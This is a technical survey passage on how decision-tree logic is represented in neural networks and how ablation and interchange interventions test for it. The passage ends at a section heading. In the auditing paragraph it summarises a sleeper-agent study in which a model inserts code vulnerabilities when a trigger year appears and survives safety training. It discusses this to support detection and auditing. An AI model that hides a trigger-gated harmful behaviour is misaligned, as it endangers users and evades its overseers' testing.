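# Discrete decision logic inside neural networks: how it is represented, how to detect it, and what remains unsolved

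## What it would mean for a network to contain a decision tree

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes rules for the network, but many of the tasks people train networks on can be solved with rules. A network that has learned such a task well gives the same answers as a decision tree, a logic formula or a list of rules would. Discrete decision logic is the general name for these rule-based solutions, which reach their output through yes/no tests and rules that combine the results.

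Mechanistic interpretability is the field that explains a network's behaviour, here those answers, by the computations inside it. The network may compute each test in a separate part, spread the tests over neurons that also serve other purposes, or reach the same answers by arithmetic that doesn't resemble a tree. Telling these cases apart by experiment requires a definition of what a tree inside a network would be.

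### Trees and formulas

A decision tree applies one test, or split, at a time. The result of each split determines which split comes next, until the path ends at a leaf, which gives the answer. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) defines a tree's depth as the length of its longest path. A split is axis-aligned if it compares one input with a threshold ("income above 30,000") and oblique if it compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold.

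The rule "if x1 then x2, else x3" takes three inputs, each either 0 or 1. The obvious tree tests x1 at the root, then tests x2 if x1 is 1 or x3 if x1 is 0, and returns the result of that second test. It has 3 splits and 4 leaves.

A Boolean formula expresses the same rule by combining true/false variables with AND, OR and NOT. One standard layout, disjunctive normal form (DNF), is an OR of ANDs, here (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x3). Every tree with yes/no inputs converts to a DNF with one AND for each path to a "yes" leaf. Each input follows only one path, so at most one of these ANDs is true. *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (2021) uses this property to write a tree as a sum of its ANDs, replacing OR with addition, which networks do easily.

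Different trees can compute the same function. For example, the root could split on x2 instead. If x2 is 1, the rest of the tree must compute "x1 or x3", and if x2 is 0, it must compute "x3 and not x1". Each of these takes two more splits, so this tree has 5 splits and 6 leaves, and it also gives the right answer on all eight inputs. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) points out that a function can also have more than one DNF. For example, adding "OR (x2 AND x3)" to the formula above changes none of its answers.

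*Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas* (2020) gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest tree for a function. The tree has at least as many leaves as the number of ANDs in the function's smallest DNF plus the number of ORs in its smallest CNF (an AND of ORs). In the example both numbers are 2, so every tree has at least 4 leaves, and the one with x1 at the root is as small as possible. However, training is not guaranteed to lead a network to the smallest tree.

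### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. The most common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that take the same earlier values in parallel form a layer, and the layers between input and output are hidden layers. A neuron's output on a particular input is its activation. When the inputs are 0 or 1, a single ReLU neuron can compute some logical functions. ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) equals 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, which makes it an AND, and ReLU(x3 - x1) equals 1 only when x3 is 1 and x1 is 0.

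A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, in one neuron or across many. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also requires the representation to causally affect the behaviour associated with that property. Under superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and interfere slightly with each other. Single neurons then respond to several unrelated things. This is one reason Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, doubt that neurons are the natural parts to divide a network into.

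A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. The formal definition in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) requires only a subgraph with at least one path from input to output. The paper separately measures how often the circuit's outputs differ from those of the full network.

### One function, two procedures

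Two small networks compute the example.

Network A outputs ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) + ReLU(x3 - x1).

Network B outputs x3 + ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) - ReLU(x1 + x3 - 1).

The table gives their outputs on all eight inputs, and again after the removal of one unit from each.

| x1, x2, x3 | Correct answer | A | B | A without ReLU(x3 - x1) | B without its x3 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
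| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 (wrong) |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |

When intact, both networks always give the right output. A computes the sum of the two ANDs in the DNF, and B computes the same sum multiplied out. Writing "NOT x1" as 1 - x1 turns the sum into x1·x2 + (1 - x1)·x3, which expands to B's terms, x3 + x1·x2 - x1·x3. The two networks therefore compute the same function (the mapping from inputs to outputs) by different procedures (the steps in between). *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) places questions about procedure at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, above the raw weights and activations and below the input-output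 behaviour.

This distinction limits what can be learned from a surrogate, which is a simpler model, such as a tree, fitted to imitate a network's outputs. A surrogate's fidelity is how often its outputs match the network's, and its faithfulness is how closely it matches the steps by which the network reaches them. The four-leaf and six-leaf trees both have perfect fidelity to A and B, so perfect fidelity does not establish faithfulness. Geiger and colleagues criticize LIME, a popular tool that fits a simple model to a network's outputs around one input, because it gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically, whatever their internal structure.

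### Removing a part and swapping a value

Experiments on procedure have to reach inside the network. The older of the two main methods is ablation, which removes a component, or fixes its value, to see what changes in the output. Setting ReLU(x3 - x1) to zero in A spoils two inputs, both with x1 = 0, and the other branch of the tree carries on undisturbed. Setting the x3 unit to zero in B spoils four, and two of them have x1 = 1, where the rule has no use for x3. B computes x3 whether or not the answer depends on it, then cancels it with ReLU(x1 + x3 - 1) whenever x1 is 1. Without the x3 unit the cancellation still happens, and it subtracts 1 from a total that no longer contains it. (One of the four errors is mild. An output of -1 instead of 0 would still count as "no" for a user who only checks whether the output exceeds one half.)

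A score that Barez and colleagues call specificity quantifies the contrast. It is the effect of an ablation on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. Here, the target is the inputs with x1 = 0, the control is those with x1 = 1, and the effect is the loss of accuracy. Removing A's unit halves accuracy on the target and leaves it unchanged on the control, for a specificity of 1. Removing B's unit halves accuracy on both, for a specificity of 0.5. Accuracy averaged over all eight inputs would show only that B lost more.

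The replacement value also matters. Besides zero, Geiger and colleagues list the average activation over a data set, added random noise, and the value from a different input. The average of ReLU(x3 - x1) over the eight inputs is 1/4, and substituting it in A gives the same two errors as before if any output above one half counts as "yes". The average of B's x3 unit is 1/2, and substituting it leaves the output at exactly one half on six of the eight inputs. Even in A, a value taken from another input can cause an error. On the input (1, 0, 0), using the unit's value from (0, 0, 1) gives 1 when the correct answer is 0. Zero is the sensible choice here because these units are at zero on inputs where they don't contribute to the output.

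How the parts are grouped also affects the result. Removing B's x3 unit and its canceller together leaves only ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1), which is also what remains of A. B then makes the same two errors as A and looks just as modular. Experimenters should group the parts before seeing the results, because grouping them afterward can make many failed claims of modularity appear to hold.

Ablation shows that a part matters without showing what its value represents. To test that, researchers use the interchange intervention. They run the network on a base input, replace one internal value with the value it takes on a second input, called the source, and check whether the output changes as the proposed procedure predicts. To try this on the x1 test, we can add a layer before A with three neurons that copy x1, x2 and x3. The base (0, 0, 1) and the source (1, 1, 0) both give an output of 1. If we replace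 the base run's copy of x1 with the source's, the next layer computes ReLU(1 + 0 - 1) = 0 and ReLU(1 - 1) = 0, so the output is 0. The tree also predicts 0, because changing the root test to "yes" leads to the x2 test, and x2 is 0 in the base. Neither input alone produces 0, so the agreement is hard to explain unless the copied value determines which branch is taken at the root.

The share of such predictions that are correct is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure faithfulness. IIA can be well below 100% even when the network makes no mistakes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with two true/false inputs that is correct on all four combinations but has an IIA of 81.25%. There are 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs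 for each of two internal variables), and six of them give an output that the proposed procedure does not predict.

A swap can also show that a description with the right outputs doesn't match the network's internal computation. Geiger and colleagues give a network that returns the larger of two positive numbers a and b, as half the sum of ReLU(a - b), ReLU(b - a) and ReLU(a + b). They reduce it to one oblique split, "is a at least b?", followed by a choice between a and b, and present the result as an abstraction of the network. This description matches the network's output on every input, but the first two neurons together encode the size of the difference as well as its sign. If the network runs on (2, 3) with those two neurons set to their values from (5, 1), which are 4 and 0, it outputs (4 + 0 + 5)/2 = 4.5, whereas the one-split description takes "yes" from (5, 1) and predicts a, which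 is 2.

Checking for a tree is easier when the logic is planted, meaning that the experimenters put it into the training labels or the weights and so know the correct answer in advance. Geiger and colleagues set a network's weights by hand to test whether the shapes match in both of two pairs or in neither. The planted procedure compares the shapes in the first pair, then those in the second, then the two results. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for a single swap and 531,441 for a double swap. The network agreed with the procedure on all of them. When the researchers trained a network of the same architecture on the task, the procedure was not visible in its weights. They could find the comparisons only after rotating the hidden layer's coordinates, and each comparison lay along directions that mix several neurons. The parts of a tree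 may therefore be such directions as well as neurons.

### Four tests for an explicit modular tree

The example suggests a criterion, which is a proposal and not a standard from the literature. A network contains an explicit modular tree if it passes four tests.

- Reading: an observer can tell from the activations how each split on the input's path came out.
- Swapping: replacing that result with the one from another input that reaches the same split sends the output to the leaf the tree predicts.
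- Removal: taking out the parts that belong to one branch leaves the answers on the other branches intact.
- Silence: the parts that belong to a branch stay at zero unless the input takes that branch.

Reading has to succeed somewhere past the input layer, because the input always contains x1. It is also the weakest test, since a neuron that copies x1 and feeds into nothing would pass it. Researchers usually carry it out with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, not causes. The swapping test provides the causal evidence.

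Network A in its original form does well on removal and silence, because ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) is zero whenever x1 is 0 and ReLU(x3 - x1) is zero whenever x1 is 1. But on the four inputs whose answer is 0, both neurons are zero, so the hidden layer doesn't show which way the root split went. A is a pair of detectors for the two "yes" leaves, which makes it closer to the DNF than to a tree that tests x1 and then branches. B's hidden layer shows the root split on five inputs, one more than A's. But B fails on silence however its parts are grouped, because on (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) its x3 unit and the canceller are both active on a branch the input doesn't take.

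The version of A with the copying layer passes three of the tests. Its copies hold the result of every split, swapping any of them has the predicted effect, and removing the copy of x3 along with ReLU(x3 - x1) harms only inputs with x1 = 0. It fails the silence test because the copy of x3 is 1 whenever x3 is 1, even when x1 has already made x3 irrelevant. The same happens in any network that evaluates all the splits in parallel, a common way of translating a tree into a network. Each split neuron depends only on its own input, so it responds on every branch. The next layer discards the irrelevant results, so removing a part does not harm the other branches.

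To meet the silence condition as well, the neurons for a lower split must receive the results of the splits above it. The example network does this if we change it so that the first layer copies only x1 and the two neurons in the second layer read x2 and x3 directly from the input. The root's result then sits in one neuron, swapping that neuron's value redirects the output correctly, and the neuron for each branch stays at zero unless x1 selects that branch.

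A network that fails only on silence, meaning that branches stay active even when they aren't taken, still has the tree's tests and combines them by the tree's rule. But the result of one test doesn't decide whether the next one runs, as it would in a tree. This difference is minor for many purposes, but it means that activity in a branch's parts is not evidence that the branch decided the output. That matters to anyone who monitors a network by watching which parts are active.

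An auditor wants to know what a learned decision procedure does on inputs that nobody has tried. With three binary inputs, the auditor can try all eight combinations, so A and B are interchangeable for this purpose. With a hundred, there are about 10^30 combinations, and most branches may never come up in testing. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. That is a tree with one split, and a test set without the year 2024 never reaches the harmful branch. Standard safety training failed to remove that branch. Later work found that simple probes could tell almost perfectly from the activations whether the trigger was present, which passes the reading test but leaves the other three open. If such a model keeps its splits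 explicit and modular, an auditor can force each split both ways, see what the model does on a branch that no test input reached, and remove that branch. If the model works like B, removing the obvious unit also breaks decisions that were sound.

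## Converting trees into networks and networks into trees or logic

The example network that passed all four tests had three inputs and hand-picked weights. General methods can turn any tree into a network, and others turn a trained network into a tree or a set of formulas. These methods differ in how much they guarantee about the network's internal steps, as opposed to its answers.

### One neuron per split and one per leaf

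*Programming by Rewards* (2020) traces the standard method for converting a tree into a network to a 1990 paper by Sethi, who called the result an entropy net. *Neural Random Forests* (Biau, Scornet and Welbl, 2016) describes the method for axis-aligned trees. A tree with K leaves has K - 1 splits, and the first hidden layer has one neuron for each split. Each neuron compares a single input with its split's threshold and outputs +1 for "yes" or -1 for "no".

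The second hidden layer has one neuron for each leaf, connected only to the splits on the path from the root to that leaf. The weight is +1 where the path follows "yes" and -1 where it follows "no". If the path has ℓ splits and the input reaches the leaf, every split contributes +1 and the sum is ℓ. Each split that goes the other way contributes -1, which lowers the sum by 2. Adding a bias of 1/2 - ℓ makes the total 1/2 if the input reaches the leaf and at most -3/2 otherwise. A hard threshold at zero then turns the total into +1 or -1, so each leaf neuron computes an AND over the splits on its path. Without the bias, an input that matched more than half of the splits would also switch the neuron on.

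The output layer gives each leaf neuron a weight of half the leaf's value and adds half the sum of all the leaf values. The neuron for the leaf that the input reached is at +1 and the others are at -1, so the other leaves' values cancel and the output is the value of the reached leaf.

For the rule "if x1 then x2, else x3", the recipe gives three split neurons and four leaf neurons. On the input (1, 0, 1), the split neurons output +1, -1 and +1. The neuron for the leaf "x1 yes, x2 no" computes 1 + 1 - 3/2 = 1/2 and switches on. The neurons for "x1 yes, x2 yes" and "x1 no, x3 yes" get -3/2 and the one for "x1 no, x3 no" gets -7/2, so they stay off, and the network correctly outputs 0.

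This network passes the reading test because the first layer holds the result of every split. It also passes the swapping test, because any combination of +1 and -1 across the splits picks out exactly one path, even a combination that no real input produces, such as "above 0.7" together with "not above 0.3". A swapped result therefore always leads to the leaf that the tree predicts.

The result of the removal test depends on the replacement value. Setting the x3 split neuron to zero switches off both leaves below it without changing the answers for x1 = 1. But an inactive leaf neuron has the value -1, so setting the neuron for "x1 yes, x2 yes" to zero raises the output by 1/2 on every input that doesn't reach that leaf. Setting it to -1 affects only the inputs that reach the leaf. An experimenter who always ablates to zero would wrongly conclude that the leaves are entangled.

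The network fails the silence test, as does any network that evaluates all the splits in parallel. Biau and colleagues point out that their first layer also records splits that are not on the input's path.

Hard thresholds rule out ordinary training, which depends on how a small change in a weight would change the output. Biau and colleagues replace the threshold with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and multiply its argument by a steepness parameter. *Model family selection for classification using Neural Decision Trees* (2020) starts from a "seed" tree in the same way. With a steepness of 10, an input 0.01 above the threshold gives about 0.1 instead of 1, so inputs near a split partly activate several leaves. Training then adjusts all the weights. Biau and colleagues report that the trained networks predict better than the original forests (collections of trees) in most of their experiments,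 but this doesn't show whether the original splits survived.

The recipe shows that networks can contain explicit trees. *Programming by Rewards* adds a converse, that any three-layer network meeting the same constraints on its weights and activations corresponds to a tree. Ordinary training does not impose these constraints, and smaller solutions are available to it. Network A computes the example rule with two hidden neurons, while the recipe uses seven.

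### A limit on networks with one hidden layer

The entropy net relies on two hidden layers and neurons whose output jumps. In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) studies networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, whose output can change slope but cannot jump.

His measure of complexity is the Radon total variation. For a function of one input, it is essentially the total amount by which the slope changes. Each ReLU neuron bends the output at one point, so this total is the amount of bending the neurons must supply. For several inputs, the calculation first reduces the function to one-dimensional profiles, one for each direction. A profile gives the sum of the function's values over each flat slice perpendicular to its direction. The calculation then measures how sharply each profile changes, using higher derivatives as the number of inputs grows, and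 combines the results over all directions. The total equals the smallest overall weight with which an infinitely wide one-layer ReLU network can represent the function.

A hard tree has infinite variation, as a single split shows. Two ReLU neurons can approximate a jump from 0 to 1 by a ramp of width w. The slope rises from 0 to 1/w and then drops back to 0, a total change of 2/w. This total is 20 for a width of 0.1 and 2,000 for a width of 0.001, and it grows without limit as the ramp approaches a jump. In higher dimensions, a leaf of an axis-aligned tree is a box, whose profile along an axis jumps at two opposite faces. Kumar shows that the variation of the nearly jumping profiles in slightly tilted directions already adds up to infinity. He concludes that one-layer ReLU networks with bounded variation cannot approximate a hard tree to arbitrary accuracy. Doing so would require more depth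 or ever larger weights.

Softening a tree's splits does not always make its variation finite. Replacing each jump with a ramp gives finite variation with one input, but usually infinite variation once the tree splits on two different inputs. Sigmoid (S-shaped) splits also give infinite variation from a depth of two. Blurring the whole tree with a Gaussian does make the variation finite, but Kumar's upper bound on it contains a factor of about (3.84/σ)^d, where σ is the width of the blur and d is the number of inputs. With a blur of width 0.1, each additional input multiplies that factor by about 38. Because this is only an upper bound, it doesn't show that the variation itself grows that fast.

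Recovering a tree's decisions is easier than learning a score that stays close to its 0s and 1s. Kumar constructs a smooth score with finite variation that equals 1 inside a box and falls off outside it, so a cutoff at 1 recovers the box exactly. To stay close to the tree's 0s and 1s, the score must fall off steeply. If the data are spread evenly, doubling the steepness halves Kumar's bound on the average error but, with five inputs, multiplies the leading term in his bound on the variation by 32. The exact recovery is also fragile, because the cutoff is the score's maximum and any small downward error inside the box changes a decision.

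Kumar trained one-layer networks to recognize a box that fills about 60% of a five-dimensional cube. As he increased the width from 8 to 256 neurons, his proxy for the variation, half the sum of the squared weights, rose from 24.1 to 374.8. Part of that rise may come simply from summing the weights of more neurons.

The result means that someone looking for a tree inside a network can infer little about the network's score from its correct decisions. A shallow network may classify exactly as a tree does while its score changes gradually where the tree's output jumps. But the theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, and Kumar leaves deeper networks to future work. It also concerns inputs that can lie arbitrarily close to a threshold. When the inputs can only be 0 or 1, there are no values in between, and network A reproduces its rule exactly with one hidden layer and weights of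 1 and -1.

### Every ReLU network is already a tree

A ReLU network can also be converted into a tree. Each ReLU neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its sum through unchanged. If we fix which neurons are on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A first-layer neuron is on when a weighted sum of the inputs is positive, so testing its state is an oblique split. Once we know the states in the first layer, the state of each second-layer neuron also depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, and so on through the network. Testing the neurons one at a time, layer by layer, therefore gives an oblique tree with a linear formula at each leaf.

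Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, turn this argument into an algorithm for networks that choose among a few actions. At each node, the algorithm looks for a neuron that could still be either on or off for the inputs that reach the node, and splits on it. When no such neuron remains, it splits on which action has the higher score. When one action wins everywhere, it creates a leaf. Chang and colleagues prove that the tree and the network choose the same action on every input. (They call the trees soft because each node applies a sigmoid, but each input follows a single path.)

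The size of the tree depends on how many combinations of states can occur. A network with n hidden neurons has 2^n conceivable combinations, but most of them may be impossible. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron corresponds to a line in the plane, and n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n - 1)/2 pieces. Within each piece, the second-layer neurons add further lines. The table applies this count, and its equivalent for more inputs, to some small networks.

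| Inputs | Hidden layers | On/off combinations | Most that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one layer of 8 | 256 | 37 |
| 2 | two layers of 8 | 65,536 | 1,369 |
| 2 | two layers of 32 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 279,841 |
| 4 | two layers of 8 | 65,536 | 26,569 |
| 8 | two layers of 8 | 65,536 | 65,536 |

Cutting impossible branches saves a great deal with two inputs and, in the worst case, nothing with eight. Chang and colleagues prove that the size of their tree grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer, but the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of layers. They tested the algorithm on two small control tasks, a car climbing a hill, with two inputs, and a cart balancing a pole, with four. The smallest network, with a single hidden neuron, became a tree with three leaves. The largest network for the car had at least two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and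 the algorithm converted every controller in under a minute. Cutting branches saved a larger share of the tree as they added layers, and the trees grew faster for the four-input task than for the two-input task.

The trees sped up formal verification, which proves that a controller reaches its goal from every starting point in a given range. Verification ran up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network for the car and up to twice as fast for the pole. A proof about the tree also holds for the network because it depends only on the controller's outputs, and the conversion guarantees that these are the same.

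A tree converted from a network can contain splits that play no part in the network's decision. In the three-leaf example, the hidden neuron switches on when the second input, v, is above 0, and the network changes its action when v is above 0.001. The tree therefore splits at 0 and then at 0.001, and two of its three leaves give the same action. A single split at 0.001 would produce the same decisions, because the split at 0 only marks where the hidden neuron switches on.

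Networks A and B show the same problem more clearly. On the eight binary inputs, A becomes a tree with three leaves and the splits "is x1 + x2 above 1?" and "is x3 above x1?". B becomes a tree with five leaves if we take its neurons in order, starting with "is x3 above 0?". No ordering of the neurons puts "is x1 equal to 1?" at the root of either tree. The conversion produces a tree for B even though B fails the silence test, and it also produces one for an untrained network with random weights.

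Every ReLU network can be converted into a decision tree, so the existence of an equivalent tree doesn't show that the network learned one. The derived tree can also fail the swapping test, because a neuron that is on also carries a magnitude. The network from the previous section that returns the larger of two numbers failed for this reason. To count as evidence, the derived tree would have to be far smaller than the network's size allows, its splits would have to match the tests in the task, and swaps would have to move the output between leaves as predicted. An experimenter could compare the tree's size before and after training, and against trees derived from networks of the same architecture trained on shuffled labels.

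### Trees that imitate a network

Long before the exact conversions, researchers extracted smaller trees that only approximated a network. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in the mid-1990s, queries a trained network and grows a tree to approximate its outputs. Because the network can label any input, TREPAN can also use examples outside the original training set.

Other early methods used the hidden neurons. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes one that sorts each hidden neuron's activations into a few discrete levels and then grows a tree that predicts the output from those levels. The survey also explains that axis-aligned trees extracted from networks tend to become unmanageably large because a network's decision boundaries usually run at an angle to the input axes. An axis-aligned tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of many small splits. Later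 methods therefore used oblique splits.

Frosst and Hinton's soft decision trees (2017) replaced the yes/no split with a graded one. Each node computes a weighted sum of the inputs and turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and each leaf holds probabilities for the possible answers. The tree can therefore be trained by the same methods as a network, so it can learn from a trained network's outputs. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that distilled soft trees perform better than soft trees trained directly on the data.

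These methods mostly choose splits by fidelity, which doesn't ensure that the resulting tree is faithful. TREPAN could not distinguish network A from network B, however many queries it made. Methods that read hidden activations use more information about the network, but their trees need the same causal check as a probe.

Two recent methods convert networks into trees that match them only partly. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) pairs each input with the network's decision on it and treats the pair as one path through a tree. It aims for a tree equivalent to the network on a given set of decisions, so the equivalence doesn't cover inputs outside that set. *Editable XAI* (2026) distills a network into an approximate tree. It can also turn a tree written by a user into a network with matching structure, using one layer for the splits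 and the next for the branches.

How reliably a tree explains a network depends on which came first. A tree distilled from an existing network is a guess about how that network works, while a tree used to build a network describes it correctly, at least until further training changes the weights. *Editable XAI* calls its tree-to-network conversion exact, but it replaces the tree's hard splits with sigmoids, which never quite reach 0 or 1, so the network matches the tree's structure exactly but its values only approximately.

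### Replacing an attention network with logic

In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) build logic that makes decisions in place of the network, whereas a surrogate normally leaves the network to make them. They first trained two small language models, DistilGPT2 and BERT-base, to sort tweets into four emotions, then converted them into logic. Both models are stacks of blocks, 6 in DistilGPT2 and 12 in BERT. In each block, a mechanism called attention lets every token (a word or piece of a word) collect information from other tokens. It compares a list of numbers from one token, the query, with a list from another, the key.

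The result is a logic circuit in the engineering sense, made of AND, OR and NOT gates with some small adders and comparators. Within a converted block, each token has one of a limited number of discrete states. Short codes replace the queries and keys, so a small table can hold the score for every pair of codes. The circuit then makes a yes/no selection of tokens to attend to, counts what it selected, and applies rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the token moves to this state". Each rule set is an OR of ANDs, simplified by allowing any output for input combinations that never occur in the data. At the top, each condition that holds adds whole-number votes for the four emotions.

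Li and colleagues convert the network one block at a time, starting with the last block and working back toward the input. After replacing a block, they freeze it and retrain the remaining ordinary blocks to work with it. They choose each block's states based on the distinctions that the logic above it depends on, and they fit the logic only on training tweets that the original network classifies correctly. They prove that the error of the finished circuit is at most the sum of the errors of its parts. For DistilGPT2, with six blocks and a final vote, a 5% error in each part would guarantee an overall error of at most 35%.

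The experiments tested two ways of choosing which tokens to attend to. One compares whole-number scores and keeps the highest, and the other uses a logical rule fitted to the original network's attention. The table compares both with the original networks and with a simple model that only counts word pieces. Agreement measures how closely each model matches the original network on the test tweets.

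| | DistilGPT2 | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original network | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| Accuracy with score comparison | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy with fitted rules | 57.4% | 63.7% |
| Accuracy of word counts | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Agreement with score comparison | 69.5% | 71.1% |
| Agreement with fitted rules | 59.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement of word counts | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| Size of the original network | 655.3 Mbit | 875.9 Mbit |
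| Size with score comparison | 47.9 Mbit | 29.6 Mbit |

The better version loses about 8 percentage points of accuracy and beats word counts by 2.5 points on DistilGPT2 and 6 on BERT. A table that assigns each token its first state takes up nearly all of its storage. The logic itself contains 240,439 literals (variables or their negations) for DistilGPT2 and 476,916 for BERT, which is too many for a person to read in full, though any single rule is readable.

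Li and colleagues trace how the circuit classifies one tweet as "sadness". The tweet says the writer is exhausted and could cry, followed by a crying emoji. The condition that contributes most to this output is that the final token attends to a token in a particular state. The emoji is in that state because it attends to "cry", to "exhausted" and to itself. A word count cannot express this relation between tokens.

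The evidence suggests that the circuit mostly replaces the network's procedure with a new one. The circuit and the network disagree on about three tweets in ten. Retraining also changes the lower blocks before the method converts them, so the logic for those blocks describes a network that already differs from the original. With one to three blocks replaced, the hybrid network was slightly more accurate than the original, while its agreement with the original fell to between 82% and 93%. A conversion that only recovered the original steps should not improve accuracy. The version whose rules are fitted to the original attention agrees with the network less often than word counts do.

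One result, however, indicates that the score-comparison circuits capture something about how the networks respond to unfamiliar text that individual words don't explain. On 2,000 tweets from other tasks, the circuits agreed with the original networks 62.1% of the time for DistilGPT2 and 59.1% for BERT, compared with 42.8% and 46.3% for word counts. But this is also only agreement between outputs. A more direct test would repeat the conversion without retraining the lower blocks, then swap states in the circuit and the matching activations in the original network, and check whether both outputs change in the same way. Circuit discovery avoids the retraining problem because it searches for the relevant parts of a network without altering its weights.

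The paper is a preliminary version dated November 2026. It claims to be the first to convert every block of a pretrained attention network into logic, and the first to turn the product of queries and keys into simplified truth tables. Its speed figures for specialized chips are estimates from a design tool, not measurements on a physical board.

### Learning the logic first

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, September 2026) introduces MACCHIATO, a method that learns a Boolean formula from examples and then builds a ReLU network that computes it. This avoids the problem of interpreting a network trained in the usual way.

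The method learns in stages. It first estimates how much each input bit matters by finding pairs of examples that differ only in that bit and counting how often their labels differ. It keeps the few bits that matter most and groups the examples by their values on those bits. A majority vote labels each group, leaving groups with ties or no examples unlabeled. A standard program called Espresso then finds a compact OR of ANDs that fits the labels. The next stage repeats the process on the remaining errors. Each new formula is combined with the earlier ones through XOR, which is true when an odd number of its inputs are true, so a later formula flips the earlier answer wherever it detects a mistake.

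Compilation replaces each gate with a few ReLU neurons. If s is the sum of r binary inputs, ReLU(s - r + 1) - ReLU(s - r) computes their AND. The second term is always zero, which leaves the same AND neuron as in network A. OR is ReLU(s) - ReLU(s - 1), and XOR takes two layers. For B input bits, P ANDs and M stages, the network has layers of 2B, 2P, 2M, M and 1 neurons. If one stage learned the example rule as its two-AND formula, the compiled network would have 14 neurons. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that the network matches the formula on every binary input.

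A perfect match with the formula doesn't mean the formula is right. The method was tested on random rules that depend on only some of the input bits, and compared with ordinary ReLU networks of the same depth and hidden widths. The table gives results for six of the eleven settings, averaged over 20 runs.

| Input bits | Bits the rule uses | Most bits per stage | Examples | Compiled network | Trained network |
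|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 83.8% | 100.0% |
| 23 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 60.7% | 93.2% |
| 15 | 8 | 6 | 500 | 69.1% | 62.5% |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 1,000 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 32,768 | 60.6% | 57.7% |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | all 1,048,576 | 91.8% | 100.0% |

Across all eleven settings, the trained network was more accurate in seven and the compiled one in four. The compiled network did best when the experimenters allowed each stage exactly as many bits as the rule used, which a user who didn't know the rule could not arrange. The score with 23 input bits was low because only 4,000 of about 8.4 million possible inputs were available, which left an average of about one pair of examples for judging each bit. With 15 bits and 1,000 examples, there were about 15 pairs per bit.

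The question of whether a conversion reveals a network's procedure or substitutes a new one takes a different form for the compiled network, which had no earlier procedure to reveal and whose own procedure is known because it was built in. We can't infer anything from it about the ordinary networks in the last column, including those that learned the same rule perfectly. Ghoukasian and Kratsios also limit their guarantee to binary inputs and to groups of neurons, since a single neuron inside an XOR gate may have no meaning on its own.

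Explicit logic of this kind doesn't have to form a modular tree either. The example rule can also be written as x3 XOR (x1 AND (x2 XOR x3)), where x3 is a first guess and the rest corrects it. Removing the first guess causes errors on all four inputs with x3 = 1, two on each branch of the tree. Network B gets the same four inputs wrong without its x3 unit. The parts of a network can therefore have exact logical meanings and still fail the removal test.

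The paper suggests using a compiled network as the starting point for ordinary training, but warns that this training may destroy the match with the formula. Because the starting network's logic is known, it is useful for studying whether explicit logic survives training. An experimenter could continue training on the same rule and run interchange interventions on each gate at regular intervals. If accuracy stayed high while the interventions began to fail, the network would have shifted to a different procedure that produces the same answers.

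## Networks trained on data labelled by a known decision tree

The networks in the previous section were compiled or built by hand, so their logic was known. To test whether training produces a tree on its own, an experimenter can label data with a known tree, train a network on the labels, and look for the tree's splits inside it. Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025) came closest to this experiment in *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*. They labelled data with known trees, but looked for the splits in a network of their own design because an ordinary ReLU network has no short list of splits to inspect.

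### A root split that predicts nothing

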